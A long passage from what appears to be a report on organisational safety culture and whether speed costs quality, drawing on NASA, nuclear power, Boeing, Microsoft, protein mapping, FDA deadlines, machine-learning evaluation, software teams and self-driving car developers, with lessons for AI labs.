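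The reforms may also have done some good. The shuttle flew 24 missions safely before Challenger, and 87 more between its return to flight and the loss of Columbia. If the risk of losing a shuttle had stayed at one in 25 flights, the chance of 87 safe flights would have been about 3%. That suggests an improvement, though one accident is a poor guide to the original risk. Analysts working for Congress in 1989 thought the shuttle might be 98% reliable. At that rate the chance of 87 safe flights was 17%, so NASA could have been lucky.

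The board traced the culture back to the Apollo programme of the 1960s, which combined great confidence with close attention to detail and a lot of testing. NASA went on thinking of itself as the one organisation that knew how to fly people into space, and dismissed a series of outside panels that disagreed. If this is imprinting, the founding confidence lasted, but the careful work that had justified it proved much easier to cut.

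### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the companies that owned nuclear plants realised that another meltdown anywhere could close all their plants, so each company now had a stake in how well the worst of the others ran its reactors.

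By the end of that year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the heads of the other companies, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

Embarrassment in front of rivals did not always make a company change. The industry's inspectors at INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed only after the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leaders were to blame, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

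American plants improved over the next two decades. In 1980 they produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and in 2000 they produced about 88%. Unplanned shutdowns fell from roughly seven for every 7,000 hours of operation to about one at the sites that Morrow and colleagues studied in 2010. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, the industry's trade association, NEI, credits more recent gains to the plants' culture, a strong regulator and INPO.

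NEI has an interest in saying so, and the three causes are hard to separate. Every American plant joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the weakest plants closed. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners another reason to keep their reactors running.

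This last point may explain why the change survived. An unexpected reactor shutdown is a safety problem, but it also costs the owner a great deal of money each day, so the plant's accountants and safety staff both wanted to avoid one. The old problems could return when safety and profit conflicted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but after the owner objected, it let the plant run for several more weeks.

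The regulator has been wary of ordering companies to have a good culture. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complains that the regulator's 2011 policy statement told plant owners how important a positive safety culture was but didn't require one. He has a point, but it is hard to see how an inspector could enforce such a rule, whereas the regulator can enforce a repair, a test or a shutdown.

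### Boeing before and after the merger

Critics accuse Boeing of lowering its standards, whereas NASA and the nuclear industry were trying to raise theirs. In 1997 Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas, and several McDonnell Douglas executives rose to the top of the combined firm. The critics say these managers cared more about the share price than about engineering. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters to Chicago from Seattle, where it built most of its airliners. Harry Stonecipher, who had come from McDonnell Douglas and became chief executive in 2003, told the *Chicago Tribune* that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing ran like a business rather than a great engineering firm.

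So the leadership did want a change. It is harder to show whether this led to the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Investigators did find that Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down, and had let it act on a reading from a single sensor. In both crashes that reading was wrong and the software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that a crew would react within seconds. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator, and he described the result as catastrophic.

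A committee of the US House of Representatives found strong commercial pressure behind these decisions. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who checked designs for the regulator, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, adds that Boeing offered regulators the system's record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence that it was safe. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots.

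None of this shows that Boeing was more rigorous before 1997. Two of its older 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people, and investigators blamed a rudder control that could jam or reverse. Competition is also a simpler explanation for the haste. Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning large orders for a more efficient rival, and the old management might have hurried too. Separating the two explanations would require the same measure of rigour from before and after the merger, and I know of none in the public investigations.

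Boeing's attempt at reform from the top is easier to judge, because after five years it had not reached everyone who built the aircraft. After the crashes, Boeing set up a safety committee on its board and a new safety organisation for its engineers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the four bolts that should have held it. The next month, an expert review ordered by Congress reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety culture.

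### Microsoft's halt for security

Microsoft tried something closer to what an AI lab might do. In 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through its software and did great damage. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told all employees to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose between the two. The company then stopped developing Windows for about two months, trained some 8,500 people and had them search the existing code for weaknesses.

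The work delayed the next version of Windows for servers, but that version was more secure. It needed 24 serious security bulletins in its first year, compared with 62 for the version from 2000. These are Microsoft's own counts, and attackers may have concentrated on different products in the meantime. The Blaster worm still infected the new version in 2003. From 2004 Microsoft made a set of security checks compulsory for most of its products, and other software companies later copied them.

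In 2014 Microsoft broke up the group that had led this work and moved its staff to other departments. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. A government review board reported in 2024 that a series of avoidable errors had let them in, and that the company had moved away from the priorities Gates set in 2002. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told employees to choose security over other priorities, in much the same words Gates used 22 years earlier.

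Microsoft therefore kept its security procedures for longer than it kept security a priority. Engineers could go on running the 2004 checks on Windows while the company built cloud services with weaknesses that those checks didn't cover.

### How long a lesson lasts

Statistical studies of other industries fit these histories fairly well. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010) examined organisations worldwide that launch rockets into orbit. Failures improved an organisation's later record more than successes did, and what it learned from failures faded more slowly. How much it learned also depended on the size of the failure. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that accidents improve organisations. However, the researchers measured whether rockets reached orbit, not how staff weighed safety against the schedule, and a failed launch is hard to explain away.

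*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler, 2015) is less encouraging. It followed drug companies and found that a serious error made a company pay more attention to safety and less to innovation. As time passed, attention shifted back to new products, and the risk of another serious error grew. On this account, safety and innovation are both legitimate aims that compete for a company's attention, so its safety culture keeps shifting depending on how recent its last serious error was.

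Staff turnover alone would produce some of this forgetting. If 13% of NASA's employees left each year, the average among the Silicon Valley firms in the Stanford study, and everyone were equally likely to go, fewer than one in ten of those who were there for Challenger would remain when Columbia was lost 17 years later.

### What kept a change going

In all four cases the pressure to change came from outside, through an accident or an attack, and none of the organisations had acted decisively on earlier warnings. What happened next depended a good deal on whether anybody outside kept up the pressure. The nuclear companies faced inspectors who returned every two years, backed by a regulator that could close a plant. NASA's central safety office never got the authority the commission wanted for it. Microsoft's security group depended on the support of the company's own executives, who eventually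 broke it up.

INPO's history suggests that this outside pressure can also come from within an industry, not only from the state. The nuclear industry created and paid for INPO, but no single company controlled it. It worked partly because every plant owner expected to suffer if another had an accident, which isn't true of most industries.

The US Navy achieved something similar within one large organisation. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, it began its SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented proof that critical work on a submarine's hull meets the standard. According to Kroll and colleagues, the navy has since lost only one submarine covered by the programme, the Scorpion. The navy had cut safety work from that submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner.

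Physical changes also tend to outlast changes of attitude. The shuttle's redesigned booster joints flew on another 110 missions without causing an accident, but the attitudes that had allowed the old joints to fail returned. In workplaces generally, automatic guards prevent more injuries than campaigns urging people to be careful.

Four famous cases can't show how often reform works, and only the nuclear industry's improvement was both large and lasting. Broader evidence is thin. *How can we improve safety culture in transport organizations* (Nævestad, Hesjevoll and Phillips, 2018) covers 20 studies of such attempts. Most reported an improvement, but few had strong designs, and the programmes took a lot of effort and money. Companies that make such an effort probably also have managers who care about safety, and those managers might have improved things without the programme.

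Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as a tool. They say engineers tend to imagine that they can install a safety culture like an operating system and then expect it to reduce risk by a predictable amount. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who holds power in it. It affects which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but people still have to take those actions themselves.

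Kroll and colleagues still recommend particular practices, and they explain why these often fail. One is to appoint an official critic to look for the worst that could happen. In experiments, however, people who argued against a plan only because it was their assigned role had little effect. A critic needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Some of the engineers who worked on Challenger's boosters objected to launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. Kroll and colleagues therefore think an organisation should agree in advance which objections will stop the work, so that nobody has to win the argument again on launch day.

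The warning also applies to outsiders who want to inspect a lab's culture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors periodically reassess the safety culture of frontier labs, with access to internal records and interviews with staff. If the nuclear survey is any guide, auditors will learn little by asking employees whether they feel responsible for safety, because almost everyone will say yes. They would learn more by asking what happened the last time somebody tried to stop a launch.

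## Does speed cost quality? Evidence from science, software and management

The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting safety work to return it to service sooner, but American nuclear plants became safer while producing more electricity. Both outcomes would make sense if organisations lose quality when they get faster by leaving out checks, but not necessarily when they get faster by improving how they work, for example by automating a test.

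Anyone can make the rule true by definition by assuming that a bad result means somebody skipped a check. A fair test needs evidence of both how people worked and how the work turned out, and only some studies have both.

### Races to map proteins

Biologists learn how a protein works by determining its three-dimensional shape. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model to the resulting pattern. The first team to publish gets most of the credit, so each team must decide how long to keep improving its model when a rival may be about to finish. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 of these models from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Each was the first for its protein.

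The archive suits the question because it scores every map on the same technical measures. Hill and Stein combined three that don't depend on whether the protein is interesting: how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the model predicts data the scientists held back, and how many parts of the molecule are bent into unlikely shapes.

They then estimated each protein's "potential", meaning how much attention it was likely to attract, using only facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the species it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Scientists were over 60% more likely to end up in a race for high-potential proteins (at the 90th percentile) than for low-potential ones (at the 10th). Scientists also finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the maps were 0.7 standard deviations worse, enough to move a map of average quality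 below about three quarters of the others.

When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, which suggests that it didn't arise just because careless scientists prefer famous proteins. They also allowed for the size of the molecule, since important proteins might be harder to map, but this reduced the original gap by only a tenth.

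Their best comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map many kinds of protein for others to use. These groups have less reason to race, and they publish papers on only 19% of their maps, compared with 83% for other scientists. The two kinds of team produced maps of similar quality for obscure proteins, but the other scientists' maps of high-potential proteins were clearly worse. If both kinds of team found important proteins equally hard to map, competition lowered map quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein think this is probably an underestimate, since the structural genomics groups may feel some competition too.

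Those groups were also much faster, typically depositing a map about seven months after collecting the data, compared with about 20 months for other scientists. This was partly because they rarely had to write a paper first, but they also had larger teams and worked on somewhat simpler proteins. The example fits the rule well, because skipping the paper saves months without making the map worse.

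Hill and Stein also have some direct evidence about checks, from a survey of researchers in several fields in which they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought a project very competitive reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. They may act differently in the laboratory, though, and some of the lost quality probably has nothing to do with checks. A better crystal takes time to grow, and a team in a race may settle for the one it has. So the rule has to cover any work that improves the result, not just checking.

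Later teams repaired most of the damage by mapping the same proteins again. Each repeat usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate that repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down, but that team doesn't pay for the repeat and keeps the credit. An AI lab is in a similar position if it publishes a shaky result that others spend months trying to build on.

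Scientists rushed their work on the proteins that mattered most, because those attracted the most rivals. If AI labs behave similarly, they will rush the release of their most capable models while testing minor products thoroughly.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines, like competition, can make people hurry. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff. In return, the agency had to review nine out of ten drugs on time, within six months for drugs that promised a significant advance and within 12 months, later ten, for the rest. If it missed the target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

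In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems. After the FDA found mistakes in their data, Carpenter corrected them and stood by the conclusion, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, the FDA approved 88 drugs close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, and 15% of them later had severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so a few errors in the records could noticeably change the result.

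Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Among the most promising drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times that in the fourth and twelve times that in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992.

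They then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. If, for example, 5% of the other drugs received a new warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would receive one.

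The trouble with these drugs seems to have come from hurry at the end of their reviews, which were not particularly short overall. A drug approved in the sixth month had been under review for twice as long as one approved in the third. Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that the agency had too little time for late discussions and for working out how to tell doctors about risks. If the FDA had taken another month, it might have put some of the later warnings on the label at the start.

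Difficult drugs may take until the deadline to review, and they might cause more problems whatever the FDA did. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with similar drugs approved after equally long reviews before deadlines existed. This changed the results little. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had criticised the 2008 study, and two co-authors challenged the later analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*.

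If Carpenter and colleagues are right, a rule that gives outside testers 20 days with a new model may be less protective than it looks. Its value also depends on whether the lab can still delay the launch if the testers find a problem on day 19. The drug deadlines may still have done more good than harm, since patients got useful medicines sooner.

### Machine learning and the missing repeats

Machine-learning researchers were already complaining about haste when the field was much smaller. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award at the field's main conference for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. Alchemists had discovered useful things, he said, such as ways to make glass and dye cloth, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He worried that engineers were building systems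 for health care and public debate from tricks nobody understood. He described a team whose model had stopped training properly because somebody changed how their software rounded numbers.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting. He replied that engineers often build things before scientists can explain them, as they did with the steam engine. He was largely right about progress, since models became far more capable over the following years without much of the theory Rahimi wanted.

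But Rahimi was also asking for simple experiments and careful comparisons, which don't depend on having a theory. Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and colleagues argued in *Winner's Curse?* (2018) that the field's standards of evidence had not kept up with its pace. They pointed to new methods that had beaten old ones mainly because their inventors had spent more effort tuning the new ones. When other researchers tuned the old methods equally well, much of the advantage disappeared. They recommended that researchers report how they tuned each method, remove parts of a new system one at a time to see which helped, and publish unfavourable results.

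The title refers to a problem first noticed in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A research contest can work the same way. If 20 equally good methods compete on a noisy test, the one that scores highest was probably lucky, and its score will probably fall if somebody repeats the test.

Recent work suggests that the problem persists. Hochlehnert and colleagues found in 2025 that many reported gains in mathematical reasoning shrank or vanished on re-testing. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers behind them used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell a real difference from a lucky run. Many papers also presented their tests as measures of something broad, such as reasoning, without clearly defining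 it.

Companies can exploit this noise. The website Chatbot Arena publicly ranks models using votes from people who choose the better of two unnamed models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

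Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of ten points. On average, the top scorer will land about 20 points above its true level. In reality the versions would differ in quality, and picking the top scorer is a sensible way to develop a product. Its score becomes misleading only when the company compares it with that of a rival who had one attempt.

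The rule fits this evidence. The missing check is to repeat the run and disclose the number of attempts. The check is often cheap, because re-testing a finished model costs far less than training it. Repeating the training can cost too much, as it did for Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

Weak checks do less damage when improvements are large. If luck moves a score by five points, a single run is enough to detect a gain of 40 points but is weak evidence of a gain of three. This may be how machine learning advanced so quickly on such poor evidence. Relying on weak checks is riskier in safety research, where a lab may need to know whether a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000.

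### Fast and stable software teams

The strongest evidence that speed and quality can go together comes from software. DORA, a research programme that Google bought in 2018, has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. It measures speed by how often a team puts changes into use and how long each change takes to get there. It measures stability by how often a change causes a failure that needs fixing and how long the repair takes. In most years, DORA has found that the fastest teams are also the most stable, although managers often assume that a team must choose between the two.

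The usual explanation is that fast teams make small changes and test them automatically. If a team releases five changes and something breaks, there are five possible causes. If it saves up 60 changes for a quarterly release, there are 60, some of which interact, and the people who wrote them may have forgotten the details. Automated tests also make it practical to check every change, which few teams could do by hand, so the team gets faster while checking more.

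DORA's 2024 report sorted teams into four groups:

| Group | How often teams released changes | Changes that caused a failure | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day, as needed | 5% | Less than an hour |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | Monthly to twice a year | 40% | A week to a month |

The best and worst groups fit the usual finding that faster teams are also more stable, but the two in the middle don't. Teams in the "high" group released more often than those in the "medium" group, and their changes failed twice as often. So speed and stability tend to go together, but a team can be fast without being especially careful.

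The figures also count failures per change, which makes teams that release often look better. A team that releases twice every working day makes about 500 releases a year, so a 5% failure rate means 25 failures. A team that releases four times a year with a 40% failure rate has one or two. The fast team still loses less time, because it repairs each failure within an hour while the slow team may take weeks. The fast team's record is clearly better for a shopping website, but the slow team's might be preferable for a system where one failure could do permanent harm.

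DORA relies on what people say about their own teams, and well-run companies may be fast and stable for other reasons, such as having better engineers. Its measures also miss faults nobody has noticed yet, so a security hole that attackers find three years later doesn't count as a failed change.

### What AI tools change

DORA's recent reports suggest that AI tools have weakened the link between speed and stability. In 2024 it estimated that when a team's use of AI rose by 25%, its speed of delivery fell by 1.5% and its stability fell by 7.2%. The researchers attributed this to bigger, riskier changes, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code at once. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% used AI at work. Teams that used it more were now faster but still less stable.

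In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues followed 807 open-source projects over time on the code-sharing site GitHub. All had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, between January 2024 and March 2025. They identified adopters by the settings files that Cursor users leave in a project, and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that showed no sign of using it.

They measured how much each project changed after it began using Cursor, and subtracted the change in similar projects over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a holiday or a general improvement in programming tools. It can't remove the effect of things that influenced only the adopters. For example, a developer might start using Cursor because they're about to do a lot of work.

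Adopters added about 281% more lines of code in the first month than they otherwise would have, and about 48% more in the second, but the gain then disappeared. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both stayed high. In the study by He and colleagues, rising complexity and warnings also predicted slower work later, consistent with technical debt.

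If all the lines were useful, the extra output from those two months would equal a little more than three months of ordinary work. If the added complexity then slowed the project by 10%, the slowdown would take nearly three years to use up that gain.

Warnings and complexity are only rough signs of quality. A scanner can flag harmless code, and a project that does more will usually be more complex. The tools have also improved a lot since early 2025. But the study is useful because it shows that the benefits and drawbacks appeared at different times, so a manager who judged Cursor after two months would have considered it a great success.

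The study by He and colleagues fits the rule less neatly than the protein study does, because they didn't observe whether developers skipped any checks. The developers may have checked code as carefully as before and still fallen behind because there was so much more of it. So quality can fall without anyone deciding to lower it, if the amount of work grows and the amount of checking doesn't.

A 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, is consistent with this. It covered more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes into their code, but the time spent waiting for and completing reviews rose by 91%, so review replaced writing code as the slow step. The typical change was also much larger, and bugs per developer rose by 9%.

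Review queues can lengthen surprisingly quickly. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 changes a week, and that changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review:

| Changes written per week | Average time from submission to approval |
|---|---|
| 40 | Half a working day |
| 45 | One working day |
| 48 | Two and a half working days |
| 60 | No limit, since the queue grows by ten changes every week |

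These times come from a standard formula in which the average wait, in weeks, is one divided by the spare capacity. A 20% increase in code, from 40 changes to 48, makes the wait five times as long.

A team in this position can write less, find more reviewers, or read each change less carefully. The third option is the easiest because nobody has to approve it. A reviewer who used to spend 30 minutes on a change now spends 15, and the queue disappears. The team's speed figures then look excellent, and the only sign of trouble is that reviewers ask fewer questions.

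Automated tests can replace some code review, but they catch only the problems somebody thought to test for. In August 2025 METR tried an AI agent on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that METR checked by hand was ready to use without changes. Common problems were missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. The agent ran on a model from early 2025. Newer models do far better, but their code can still pass tests without being good.

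A second AI can also review what the first one writes. This is fast and cheap, but like any redundant check, it helps little if both AIs miss the same faults. AI labs have another reason to keep people involved, because some of the code their models write goes into the systems that monitor those models.

### Fast decisions with more information

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight small computer makers in 1984 and 1985. She found that the firms that decided faster consulted more people and looked at more options, contrary to what managers who want quick decisions often assume. She and her colleagues interviewed every senior manager at each firm and reconstructed how the firm had made one or two big decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Four firms took six weeks to four months, and the other four took six months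 to a year and a half.

The fast firms used as much information as the slow ones, and often more. Their managers looked at sales orders, cash and engineering progress every day or week, so they already knew the state of the company when a decision came up. The slow firms spent their time on forecasts. One spent about six months predicting technical trends.

The fast firms also considered several options at once. A firm that Eisenhardt calls Zap needed money and explored a partnership, a stock market listing, bank loans and venture capital at the same time. When its preferred partner pulled out, it quickly made a deal with its second choice. Another firm, which she calls Presidential, studied a single plan for nine months. When the plan collapsed, it searched for an alternative for another five months.

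The fast firms had a way to settle disagreements, so these didn't slow them down. Everyone gave an opinion, and if they couldn't agree, the chief executive and the manager most affected decided. The slow firms tended to wait for complete agreement. At two of them, agreement came only after the people who objected had left.

Firms that take a long time to decide do not always decide carefully. Two of the slow firms spent months on a decision and then skipped the checks. With an annual meeting less than a month away, the head of one firm, called Alpha, chose a new product alone, although nobody had seriously analysed it. The chief executive of the other picked a strategy he had never discussed with his colleagues.

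The fast firms did better. One slow firm went bankrupt within a year, and Presidential's sales fell by 30%. Eisenhardt calls this evidence "tenuous", because many other things affect a firm's results. Success might also make decisions easier, since managers at a growing company have more money and less to argue about. She also warns that an impulsive boss who decided just as quickly, but without gathering information or considering alternatives, could make fatal errors.

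Later studies disagree about whether speed helps. Among those Shepherd and colleagues summarise, a 1991 study linked fast decisions to good results only in rapidly changing industries, while a 2003 study linked them to growth and profit more generally. But Forbes's study of new ventures and Perlow and colleagues' account of the speed trap are evidence against a benefit from speed.

Shepherd and colleagues surveyed 117 British companies to try to explain the conflict. At each company, one senior manager described how the firm had made a recent big decision and how quickly, and a different manager rated how well it had turned out. This kept a manager who was proud of a decision from praising both its speed and its result.

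Across all the companies, speed had no clear link with quality. In fast-changing markets, it helped where money and opportunities were plentiful and hurt where they were scarce, as the researchers had predicted.

The same survey is also a good test of the rule, though it wasn't designed as one. Shepherd and colleagues asked how thoroughly managers had gathered and analysed information. Thoroughness had a correlation of 0.35 with decision quality, while speed had one of 0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation between speed and thoroughness was about 0.01, so companies that decided quickly were no less thorough than the rest. The survey covers a single moment and relies on managers' opinions, so it can't prove that thoroughness caused the better decisions.

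It is hard to say which of the surveyed markets a frontier lab's market resembles. The labs have had no trouble raising money, which favours speed. But the survey also covered whether a false step could ruin the company and whether the company could control its surroundings, and a lab with several close rivals might answer pessimistically on both. The managers also judged each decision by whether it had worked out for their own company, so a lab could score well with a release that helped its sales and harmed somebody else.

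## Fast and careful developers of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the best comparison of fast and careful developers within AI. Several companies attempted the same task with different habits from the start, and researchers can measure the harm per mile because companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report their crashes to the federal government. The records of Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla are the clearest.

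### Uber's fatal test drive

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. This account comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report by America's National Transportation Safety Board.

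The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an other object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. By then it was too late to avoid the pedestrian, and Uber had designed the car not to brake hard if doing so would only soften a crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone.

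About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It rarely reviewed the videos of its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules that way in less than a year. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing failures. These findings are firmer evidence than a survey of attitudes because they describe specific things Uber did or failed to do. But investigators examined Uber's practices because someone had died, and they might have found similar gaps at other developers if they had looked.

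Uber then changed a great deal. It brought back the second operator, left the Volvo's braking on and created an independent safety department. When it simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Nobody can say whether the new habits would have lasted, because Aurora (2020), another self-driving company, announced in December 2020 that it was buying Uber's self-driving unit. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reports that the deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier.

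### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors (GM), began giving driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. According to Cruise, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

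In January 2024 Cruise (2024) released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. It found that over 100 employees knew a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to play a video of the accident and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed its car for the first collision. When safety and engineering staff asked that day whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive and chief operating officer said no.

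California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The company then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

The law firm concluded that Cruise had not meant to mislead anyone, and blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Later that year Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving the federal road safety regulator a false record to influence its investigation, according to U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal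 Investigation*.

At least one omission may have had a more ordinary cause. A paralegal sent the regulator a report that left out the dragging because nobody had told them to include it. Barkett and colleagues call this kind of failure structural secrecy.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to grow the business, so the accident may not have been the only reason. Quinn Emanuel did not assess how safe the cars were. The Cruise case is therefore good evidence that hiding a failure can be ruinous, but much weaker evidence that the company tested too little.

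### Waymo's slow start and its crash rates

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 but did not publish results from its first million miles with nobody at the wheel until early 2023 (Waymo, 2023). Its weekly rides then rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its published rates imply these totals:

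| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | About 3 | About 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 440 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | About 180 | About 1,020 | −82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Nearly half of its injury crashes were rear-end collisions, the type in which it had the smallest advantage over human drivers among the main crash types. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

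Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the comparison would still show about 74% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

Waymo's researchers produce these figures, but they publish the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published their methods. The research includes a collaboration with the insurer Swiss Re, according to Quartz (2026). Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles, so reviewers have checked the method but not the newest totals. Waymo is clearly safer than the human average, but that average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so Waymo's lead over a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be smaller.

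Some of Waymo's failures don't appear in these rates. Its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, with 19 violations recorded in Austin alone. Waymo fixed the software in late 2025, but most of the violations now under investigation happened afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

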